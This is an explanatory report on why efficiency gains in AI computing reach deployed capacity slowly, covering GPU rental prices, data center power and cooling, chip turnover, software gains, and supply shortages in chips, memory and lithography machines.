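# Deployment lag in AI computing: how supply chains, power and permits delay the benefit of efficiency gains

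## What deployment lag is and why it matters for forecasts

Deployment lag in AI computing is the time between an efficiency gain becoming available and its reaching a given share of the computing capacity in use. When a chip maker releases a processor that does the same work for half the money, nobody benefits until factories have produced it in quantity and someone has installed it in a finished data center with power, which can take months or years. This delay matters for forecasts of AI progress because much of the expected growth depends on equipment that companies have ordered but not yet switched on.

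Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consist largely of such calculations. The H100, made by Nvidia, the leading maker, dates from 2022 and belongs to the Hopper generation. Nvidia's B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. Many AI companies rent their chips, by the hour or on contracts of up to five years, from large cloud companies such as Microsoft or from smaller specialists called neoclouds. Rental prices roughly track how scarce working chips are.

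### Rising rents for old chips

A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (April 2026) by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Most observers had expected the price to fall, since Blackwell chips compute far more cheaply and should have pushed down the rent of older chips. H100 rents had already declined for more than two years. The price ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* have a midpoint of about $3.05 for the first half of 2023, and by March 2026 the midpoint had returned to its spring 2024 level. Providers had run out of chips to rent on demand, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

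SemiAnalysis attributed much of this to demand, above all from AI agents that use a lot of computation to work through long tasks. Supply also played a part. Some operators slowed or abandoned planned installations because memory had become so expensive and server makers had raised their prices by far more than their own costs had risen.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company's problem was no longer the supply of chips. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* reported that he spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because the company lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling in place. He did not say how many chips were affected or how long the delay was, so his remark shows that the problem existed at one very large buyer but gives little indication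 of its size.

Rents kept climbing through most of 2026. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and B200 rents 120%, citing data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The dollar level depends on the type of price. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53, though EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warned against comparing the two directly. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that posted prices were higher again in November, with a median of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for reserved chips. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. None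 of these figures continues the one-year contract series, since customers negotiate those contracts in private, but they all point in the same direction.

The hourly rent for a B300, one of the newer chips, rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 by November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The head of the firm that compiles the price index attributed the drop to a new US export rule. Asian operators that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American ones. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, a Taiwanese summary of that story, mentions an executive who had seen rents on some multi-year contracts fall by 30 to 40% within weeks. Hourly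 rents held up better. For example, the B200's rate rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

Unsold servers and high rents can coexist because a server in a warehouse is no substitute for one already running. In December, while looking for chips to run the Grok models, Elon Musk said he wanted only GB300s that were "actually online right now, not at some point in the future", according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. He added that rents were still rising for large, well-networked blocks of chips and falling for small ones.

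A rise in rents shows that demand has outrun the capacity in service, but a surge in demand would cause one even if new capacity took only a month to install. Deployment lag affects how long rents stay high. If operators could add capacity within weeks, a rise of almost 40% would attract new chips and soon reverse. In 2026 rents rose for most of the year, which is consistent with supply that responds slowly, but continued growth in demand could also explain it.

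### Units of measurement

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers. In an AI data center, the chips sit close together in cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws. A site also needs power for cooling and other overhead.

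Compute capacity is the computation per second that installed, powered chips can perform, so a chip in storage doesn't count. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100, roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of the older A100 chips, each capable of about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. That cluster equals about 7,500 H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can perform quite differently in practice.

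Chip counts and power capacity can also be converted into each other. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a 100-megawatt cluster holds about 48,000 GB300 chips, or roughly two kilowatts per chip including its share of the surrounding equipment. If a substation of that size is a year late, about 48,000 chips sit idle for a year, or their owner has no reason to buy them yet.

### Three quantities that forecasts tend to merge

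"AI computing is getting cheaper" can refer to the cost of a unit of computation on the newest equipment, the average cost across all equipment in use, or, loosely, the total capacity available. These can change by different amounts. Suppose an industry runs 100 units of capacity at $2 per unit per hour. A new chip halves that cost, and buyers receive 25 units of the new capacity in the chip's first year.

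| | Before | All 25 new units running | 15 of the 25 waiting for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit, newest equipment | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Average cost per unit in use | $2.00 | $1.80 | $1.91 |
| Capacity in use | 100 | 125 | 110 |

The newest equipment is 50% cheaper in both cases. The average user saves 10% if everything runs and less than 5% if most of the new chips wait for power. Even that overstates the saving, because idle chips also cost their owner money. How quickly the average catches up depends on how fast the installed stock (all chips in service, old and new) turns over.

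The rent for a chip can rise even while all the costs in the table fall. If a B300 does three times the work of an H100, a customer who can choose between them will pay at most a third of the B300's rent for the H100. That limit is about $1.52 at last November's B300 rent of $4.55, and about $2.57 at the October 2026 rent of $7.72. Plentiful new chips therefore lower the rent of old ones, but when new chips are scarce, their rent rises and customers will pay more for an H100 too. The factor of three is only an illustration, since the real ratio varies with the job. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still offer the best value for some training work.

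The same reasoning explains why, as Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, chip rental prices rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for, fell. Tokens got cheaper because each hour of chip time yielded many more of them. SemiAnalysis puts the output of Blackwell chips on demanding models at up to 30 times that of Hopper chips a year earlier, though this comparison also includes a year of changes to models and software. Rents rose because, even with these efficiency gains, customers still wanted more working chips than were available.

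### From a new design to usable capacity

Turning a finished chip design into a working cluster takes several steps. A factory makes the chips and combines them with memory, and another company builds them into servers and ships them. Meanwhile, someone has to obtain permits for the site, put up the building, and secure electricity from the grid or on-site generators. The last step is commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and network under load before handing the machines to users.

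Some of these steps have to wait for others, and some can go on side by side. Take a project with the following lead times (the time between committing to something and having it in service), all of them invented:

- Permits: 6 months, before anything else can start
- Building: 18 months
- Power connection: 30 months
- Chips: 12 months from order to delivery
- Commissioning: 3 months, once everything is in place

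If the building, the power and the chips proceed in parallel, the project takes 6 + max(18, 30, 12) + 3 = 39 months. If each step waited for the one before, it would take 69. When steps run in parallel, only the slowest affects the total, so a chip factory that delivers in 6 months instead of 12 would not make the opening any earlier. Faster power would, but only until another step becomes the slowest. If the owner installs generators within 10 months, 20 months sooner than the grid connection, the project finishes only 12 months sooner, because the building is then the slowest step.

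Chips ordered as soon as the permits came through would arrive in month 18 and wait another 18 months for power, so a careful buyer would order later. Chips pile up mainly when power or the building is delayed after the order is placed, which may be how Nadella's inventory built up.

Construction times vary widely. Epoch AI puts the time for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to reach its planned 1.2 gigawatts at about two years from the start of construction, with gas generation on site first and a larger grid connection afterwards. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years. Two years is evidently not a minimum, but one fast project is little evidence of how many could be built that quickly at once.

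The deployment lag can be shorter than the lead time. A company that broke ground on a data center in 2024 can fill it in 2026 with chips that did not exist when construction began. If enough buildings are already under way when a new chip comes out, the chip can enter service almost as fast as factories make it. The lag is long when too few buildings are under way or when the chips are scarce.

### Why forecasters care

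Many projections of AI computing multiply the amount of computation a dollar buys by the number of dollars companies spend. If the first grows by 40% a year and the second doubles, the product grows 2.8-fold a year. This product is the computation companies have paid for, which matches the computation in use only if equipment starts work on the day of the invoice. If it starts a year later, the projection for any given date is 2.8 times the capacity in use. The lag slows growth itself only if it is getting longer.

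When memory and server prices rise, as they did in early 2026, the same budget buys fewer chips. A forecaster who assumes that higher spending means more chips will therefore overcount them.

Other projections extrapolate from computation already performed, so the trend they use includes any past delays. Epoch AI starts with the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents on which xAI trained Grok 4, applies the historical growth of about five times a year, and projects 2.5 million for the largest training run two years later. It then compares this figure with Microsoft's planned Fairwater data center, which should have about twice that capacity. The site would therefore be large enough for the projected run, provided that it opens on time.

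For the industry overall, the margin may be thinner. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy estimated that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data center capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the GPU servers it expects manufacturers to ship. At two kilowatts per chip, that capacity could support nearly 30 million GB300-class chips. Forecasters who count shipments as capacity are assuming that all of those data centers will be built and have power.

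## How efficiency gains reach the machines in use

A chip's speed and power draw barely change after it leaves the factory, so a hardware gain reaches users only as operators add new chips or replace old ones. Better software, however, can raise the output of chips that have been running for years.

### How far the average trails the newest chip

A short calculation shows what determines the gap. Efficiency here means computation per watt. Suppose that operators' total power capacity grows at a continuous rate g, that they retire old chips at a rate d, and that the efficiency of the newest chips grows at a rate h. Operators then install new chips at a rate of g + d, where g covers expansion and d covers replacement. Call the efficiency of the newest chips E and the average across the stock A. New chips pull the average up faster when the gap is wide:

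dA/dt = (g + d)(E − A)

Under steady growth, A stays a fixed fraction of E, so it also grows at rate h. That gives hA = (g + d)(E − A), or

A/E = (g + d) / (g + d + h)

To express the gap as a time, find how long ago the newest chips were only as efficient as the average is today. L years ago, their efficiency was e^(−hL) times its present level. Setting that equal to A/E gives

L = ln((g + d + h) / (g + d)) / h

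Data on the largest AI sites give rough growth rates. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in IT power, or a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that computation per watt grows by a factor of about 1.43 a year. The table uses that figure throughout, and its slow-growth rows are illustrative.

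| Growth of power capacity | Retirement rate d | Average efficiency relative to newest | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times a year | 0 | 70% | 1.0 year |
| 2.3 times a year | 0.2 | 74% | 0.8 years |
| 10% a year | 0 | 21% | 4.4 years |
| 10% a year | 0.2 | 45% | 2.2 years |

A retirement rate of 0.2 means that chips last five years on average, which is within the three to six years that Epoch AI considers likely.

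Retiring old chips has little effect on the lag when the stock of chips in use grows quickly. If the stock triples every year, chips sold more than three years ago make up less than 4% of it. When growth is slow, new chips enter the stock mainly by replacing old ones, which halves the lag.

The figure of 1.43 is uncertain because it comes from a handful of record-setting sites and the two trends cover slightly different periods. When Epoch AI simulated the noise in its data, growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. If power growth stayed at 2.3 times a year, the implied efficiency gain would range from nothing to 2.2 times a year. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since Epoch AI derives most of its computing figures from its power figures, so an error in one carries over to the other. But this also means the ratio partly reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about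 which chips each company buys.

Chip specifications provide a separate check on the rate of efficiency gains. By the server figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a GB200 does about 3.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as an A100, which first shipped four and a half years earlier. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 1.33 a year. An earlier Epoch AI study of leading AI supercomputers found that performance grew 2.5-fold each year while power doubled, which implies an annual efficiency gain of only 1.25 times. With any of these values, the lag is about one year in the fast-growing case. In the slow case, it ranges from 4.4 to 5.4 years.

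Growth across the industry has been slower than at the record sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If efficiency gains account for a factor of 1.43, power capacity grows by a factor of about 1.75 a year, and the average efficiency of the machines in use trails that of the newest chips by 1.4 years.

Slow construction therefore reduces computing capacity in two ways. Operators install fewer chips, and the chips they already have make up a larger share of the total, which keeps average efficiency down. The second effect builds up gradually. The lag is constant under steady growth, but if power growth dropped from 2.3 times a year to 10% a year and nobody retired any chips, the lag would rise from 1.0 year to about 2.5 years after two years and only later approach 4.4 years.

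### Chip generations in the stock

Nvidia's sales show how this has worked in practice. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, added up from the start of 2022 to October 2025, give the following shares of the AI chips Nvidia had sold. The totals ignore retirements, and the power shares use each chip's rated draw, without the rest of the server.

| Generation | First shipped | Share of chips | Share of power | Share of computing capacity |
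|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100 and a version for China) | 2020 | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Hopper (H100, H200 and versions for China) | late 2022 | 62% | 50% | 41% |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | late 2024 | 27% | 44% | 56% |

A year after Blackwell's launch, most of Nvidia's chips in use were still Hoppers, but most of the computing capacity was already Blackwell. By these estimates, Blackwell passed half of cumulative computing capacity in the third quarter of 2025, about three quarters after Nvidia began shipping it. Hopper reached half by about mid-2023, also roughly three quarters after its first shipments. Hopper's true date is probably somewhat later, since the data leave out A100s sold before 2022. Two generations are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign that this stage is getting slower.

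Sales shift to new chips sooner than the machines in use do, so sales figures alone overstate how far a transition has gone. Blackwell brought in about a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of its revenue from computing hardware in the next quarter. By January 2026, the H100 accounted for less than 10% of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

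Not everyone gets new chips at the same time. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counted how often research papers cite each chip. The older A100 still led with 15,327 citations, followed by the H100 and H200 with 9,823 and the Blackwell family with 902. Papers appear months after the experiments they describe, so the count exaggerates the delay, but it suggests that many researchers use much older machines than the large AI companies do.

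### From sale to operation

The shares above describe chips sold, some of which were not yet running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that still has to build the chips into servers. The servers then go to a data center, where technicians install and test them. Epoch AI assumes all this takes 0.5 to 2 quarters, with a median of about one.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for that range is thin. It relies mainly on CoreWeave, a neocloud that reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. But installation is only part of the wait, and one company's experience may not be typical. Technical faults can also delay a whole generation of hardware. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months after cloud companies had received the servers.

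When the stock of chips is growing so fast, a lag of even one quarter between sale and operation makes a large difference to how many are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million would have been running with a lag of one quarter, and about 12 million with a lag of two. Epoch AI's central estimate for Google is that 3.4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents were in operation.

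Using one typical delay for every chip can also mislead. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest go into service immediately. If cumulative sales triple every year, 56% of the capacity ever sold is running at any moment. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give 33%.

The estimate of one quarter covers only the last stage, because it measures from the sale. A buyer with no building ready may order later, and the estimate doesn't include that wait. Epoch AI argues that a lasting shortage of buildings or power would eventually reduce chip sales, because customers won't keep buying hardware they can't install. Strong sales are therefore some evidence that operators were able to install most of their earlier purchases. They are weaker evidence about the latest purchases, since companies sometimes stockpile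 chips to secure their supply.

### Replacing chips without adding power

An operator that cannot get more power can still gain capacity by replacing old chips with new ones. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1.45 kilowatts, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 of them. A GB200 draws about 2.09 kilowatts and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. The same site could run about 48,000 GB200s, with a combined capacity of 121,000 H100-equivalents, a 76% increase without a new grid connection.

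Replacing old chips, however, reduces how much computing capacity each new chip adds. Those 48,000 GB200s would add 121,000 H100-equivalents in a new building with its own power, but only 52,000, or 43% as much, at the old site, because they would replace the H100s there. Swapping makes sense if an operator has new chips and nowhere else to power them, or if it can move the old ones to another site. When chips are scarcer than power, the operator does better to keep the old ones running, especially while their rental prices are rising.

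xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024. It filled the site with 200,000 Hopper chips and later added 30,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity did not change between November 2025 and May 2026, while SpaceX installed large numbers of new chips at Colossus 2 nearby. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, so SpaceX evidently did not need to replace the old machines. One site can't show how common it is to keep older chips running, but it fits an industry in which chips remain valuable for years.

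Operators could replace the chips in existing buildings more often if power gets much harder to obtain. In the slow-growth example, replacing chips at a rate of 0.2 a year cuts the lag from 4.4 years to 2.2. Replacement therefore limits how much a power shortage can hold back efficiency, if the old buildings can support the new machines.

### Why new chips may not fit old buildings

Recent chips do more work per watt, but each one also draws more power, and manufacturers pack them more densely. The maximum sustained draw of a single Nvidia chip has risen from 400 watts for the A100 to 700 for the H100, 1,200 for the B200 and 1,400 for the B300. At the level of complete machines, the jump is much larger. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's standard configurations imply the following:

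| Machine | Chips | Power per chip, including server | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server | 8 | 0.81 kW | 6.5 kW |
| H100 server | 8 | 1.28 kW | 10.2 kW |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 1.83 kW | 132 kW |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 1.94 kW | 140 kW |

A hall designed for 1,000 racks, each holding one H100 server, would have 10.2 megawatts for its 8,000 chips. The same power could run 77 GB200 racks, whose 5,500 chips have the computing capacity of about 14,000 H100s. But the cables and circuit breakers at each rack position can carry only about 10 kilowatts, and a GB200 rack needs 13 times as much. The operator would have to rewire the hall to bring the power of 13 positions to each new rack, and most of the floor would then be empty.

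Heat is the other obstacle, because almost all the electricity a rack draws turns into heat and air can remove only a limited amount. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through, cooling one H100 server takes about 0.6 cubic meters of air per second. A GB200 rack would need more than 7 cubic meters per second through a single cabinet. Water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so about two liters per second would be enough. For this reason, Nvidia designed its 72-chip racks for liquid cooling. A hall built for air cooling has fans and cold-air ducts, but these racks need pipes, pumps and heat exchangers.

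Operators can avoid some of this work by choosing smaller Blackwell servers, which spread the load over more racks, but they give up the fast connections among 72 chips that make the large racks attractive for big models. Nvidia's customers have overwhelmingly preferred the 72-chip version, according to Epoch AI.

The mismatch can affect unfinished buildings too. Developers settle the layout of power and cooling long before the chips arrive, so if a new generation needs something different, they have to change the plans or accept older hardware. A redesign of this kind delayed the data center company Core Scientific. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving room for denser racks from the start, but it then pays for equipment it may not use for years.

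### Software gains on installed chips

Gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computation needed to reach the same AI performance, and they require no construction. Developers achieve them mainly through better training and serving methods. Better training methods produce a model of a given quality with less computation, or a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one. Better serving methods get more output from a finished model on the same chips.

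Serving methods can help a great deal because much of a chip's capacity otherwise goes unused. A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. The chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

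Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through them takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Operators reduce the cost per token by serving many users together, because each pass then produces a token for each user.

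Two further methods fill the idle time. With chunked prefill, the rack processes new prompts while it waits for memory during decoding. For 870 simultaneous users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, Epoch AI's idealized formulas give 2.2 seconds per batch if the stages run one after the other and 1.3 seconds if they overlap, which raises the rack's output by about two-thirds. With speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This can triple the speed of decoding but does not speed up prefill, so Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times.

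An operator can apply a more efficient software method to every suitable chip it owns, old or new, as soon as its engineers have it working. Doubling the output of all the chips running at the end of 2025 would have added as much capacity as installing another 16 million H100-equivalents, more than the industry bought that year.

Improvements in training methods take longer to reach users. Researchers first test an idea on small models. The developer then has to include it in a full training run, evaluate the resulting model and release it. Users don't benefit until the release, so the lag depends mainly on how often a company trains and releases new models. It can do the training run on chips it already has. Forecasters of AI capabilities usually count algorithmic gains separately from growth in computing capacity.

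Prices indicate roughly how large these gains have been. Epoch AI found that the price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Chips have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so even at the slow end of the range, something other than cheaper chips must have reduced prices about sevenfold a year. Smaller models of equal quality and better serving methods are the likely explanations, but companies may also have accepted lower profit margins, so algorithmic progress may not account for the whole sevenfold drop.

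Some software gains still depend on new hardware. Blackwell chips can do arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which takes less time and memory than 8-bit arithmetic, while Hopper chips have no circuits for it. A method that relies on 4-bit arithmetic therefore spreads only as fast as Blackwell does. Physical limits also cap the gains from better serving methods. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5, the chips achieved about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed. Better software could at most raise arithmetic speed by about half and roughly triple memory speed. Further gains would require new chips or models that need less work per token.

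### How demand absorbs the savings

Software gains can soon free up chips, but only if use grows by less than efficiency does. Customers have used more AI as it has become cheaper and better. If a token takes a quarter of the computation it used to and customers want ten times as many tokens, the chips have 10/4 = 2.5 times as much work to do.

The number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4 times a year, as companies install more and better hardware. To keep up without adding chips even faster, providers would have to improve efficiency by a further factor of 2.9 every year. A one-off doubling from a method like speculative decoding would close that gap for less than eight months.

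This comparison is limited because token counts do not account for model size. If providers increasingly use small models, computation grows more slowly than the token count. The tenfold growth also does not isolate the effect of lower prices, because AI systems became more capable and gained new users at the same time. Epoch AI's estimates of supply and demand in late 2025 overlap widely, with supply at 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second and demand at 200 million to 4 billion. The world may already have been short of capacity for the long prompts that AI agents use while having plenty for short questions.

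Agents account for much of the uncertainty, since one person can use an enormous number of tokens through them. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens of input and output in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Hardware has improved especially fast for this kind of work, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI, capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate how far older chips trail newer ones at running agents.

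Spending by the largest AI companies is consistent with demand absorbing the savings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing bill is growing fourfold each year. Both companies have a strong incentive to make their models cheaper to run, and they are using the savings to serve more customers and train larger models.

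## Delays in making chips, memory and chip-making machines

When extra demand uses up the savings from better software, adding capacity requires more chips. A handful of specialized companies share the work of making an AI chip, and in 2026 several of them had more orders than they could fill.

### From design to finished server

Nvidia has no chip factories and relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to its customers' designs. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on wafers, thin discs of silicon that it later cuts into individual chips. It uses light to project the pattern for each layer onto the wafer, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

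TSMC's inventory suggests that a wafer takes roughly three to six months to make. The company held 87 days' worth of inventory, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). If TSMC paid all its costs on the first day of production, the average wafer would spend 87 days there. If costs instead build up evenly, the estimate rises to about 174 days, because a half-finished wafer adds less to inventory than a finished one. Inventory also includes raw materials and finished wafers, which lowers the estimate.

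Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Stacking lets the processor read much more data at once. The three largest memory makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists the bottom layer of HBM stacks among the products that use its 3-nanometer process, so memory and processors compete for some of the same wafers.

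Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the HBM stacks. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Other companies build the finished chips into servers, and Epoch AI estimates that assembling, delivering and installing the servers takes about one quarter.

A finished AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so whichever is scarcest limits how many chips can be made. Suppose TSMC makes 100 processors, memory makers supply enough HBM for 80, and the packaging lines can handle 60. Only 60 chips can be finished. More HBM would add nothing, and doubling the packaging capacity would add only 20 chips, because memory would then be the limit. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging method because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

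### Conversions, new machines and new plants

The fastest way to relieve a shortage is to switch existing production lines to the scarce product. According to the market research firm IDC (2025), memory makers did this in 2025, shifting capacity to HBM and server memory instead of expanding production of memory for phones and PCs. TSMC has been converting machines from its 5-nanometer process to the newer 3-nanometer one. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20% while its smartphone revenue fell 4%. Weaker demand for phones probably accounts for some of that shift, but the change still shows how much the product mix can move within months. The drawback is that each additional wafer for AI usually means one fewer for other products.

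Adding machines to an existing plant takes longer. Packaging equipment has a lead time of at least seven to nine months, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Packaging capacity could therefore catch up with demand within a year or two of a decision to expand, unless demand keeps growing faster. The plant also needs free space in its clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chip makers work. TSMC is winding down two old factories and plans to use the space to support its most advanced production.

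A new plant is the slowest option. Wei said in April that building one takes two to three years and gradually raising its output takes another one to two, for a total of three to five years. Construction of TSMC's second factory in Arizona was complete by April 2026, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2027 as the start of mass production. TSMC expects to open one new 3-nanometer plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, another there a year later, and one in Japan in 2028.

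Wei has also mentioned five to seven years, but that includes developing a new manufacturing process as well as building capacity for it. Customers who want more of an existing chip don't have to wait for a new process. Past rates of improvement in chips already reflect this development time, but it may be getting longer, since Wei said leading-edge technology keeps getting more complex.

### The queue for lithography machines

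In April 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised shareholders that the company would do everything possible to avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck. By October he had acknowledged that supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* (2026) reported that ASML was fully booked for both years and would fill new orders only from 2029. A chip maker that ordered in October would therefore wait more than two years.

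This wait may not delay a new plant much, because the building will take two to three years anyway if construction begins when the company orders the machines. The queue causes more delay at existing plants with spare room, where a machine could start work soon after delivery.

ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and again in 2028, when it would reach 110 EUV machines a year. That implies about 65 machines in 2026 (110 / 1.3²). *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives third-quarter sales of 17 machines, which fits that estimate. The company is considering perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028, which would raise that year's growth from 30% to about 44%. For larger increases, it needs a new site in Eindhoven, whose first phase should open in 2029. Chip makers can get some relief sooner because ASML also upgrades machines already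 in their factories.

TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its own expansion because it plans capacity with its suppliers well in advance. The queue probably hurts newcomers and companies that underestimated demand more. Its wait is one of the lead times that clearly grew during 2026, though it could shrink if orders fall.

### The 2026 memory shortage

Prices of DRAM and HBM nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint (cited in Yang and Chang, 2026, *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips*). In the second quarter, the average price of DRAM rose another 47% and that of NAND, the flash memory that stores files, rose 63%, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). Together, these figures suggest that DRAM cost nearly three times as much by mid-2026 as in late 2025, though the two firms may track different mixes of products. IDC expects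 memory makers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold in 2026. Manufacturers could hardly have quadrupled production in a year, so most of the increase must come from higher prices.

By December, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to an IDC figure cited in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). This figure probably overstates AI's share, because phone makers sign supply agreements too. Apple and Samsung, for example, can secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead, according to DQIndia's *Global memory shortage crisis*. The research firm TrendForce found that most suppliers had committed half of their 2027 NAND capacity through long-term arrangements, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). Some large cloud companies have secured supplies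 through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026).

Memory makers' next major additions to capacity are due in 2028. IDC expects AI and server customers to get that memory first, and other buyers to see no relief before the second half of that year. In February, IDC expected the shortage to last until at least mid-2027 (Savov, *Smartphone market to shrink 13% due to memory chip crisis, says IDC*). IDC's earliest date for relief moved back by about a year in ten months. Stronger demand could explain this even if every plant is on schedule, so the later date is weak evidence that construction has slowed. Gangwar also cites industry sources who think the shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

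### Why suppliers hesitate to expand

A memory plant ordered at the height of a boom opens years later and then produces for many years, whether or not the boom has lasted. The industry has a long history of gluts. In 2023, after the pandemic electronics boom ended and prices collapsed, Samsung's chip division, SK Hynix and Micron all made heavy losses. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) attributes part of the current shortage to lessons memory makers drew from earlier cycles. They have deliberately limited expansion, favored HBM over older products, and let prices rise. If IDC is right, the shortage is partly a business decision, and better incentives could shorten it.

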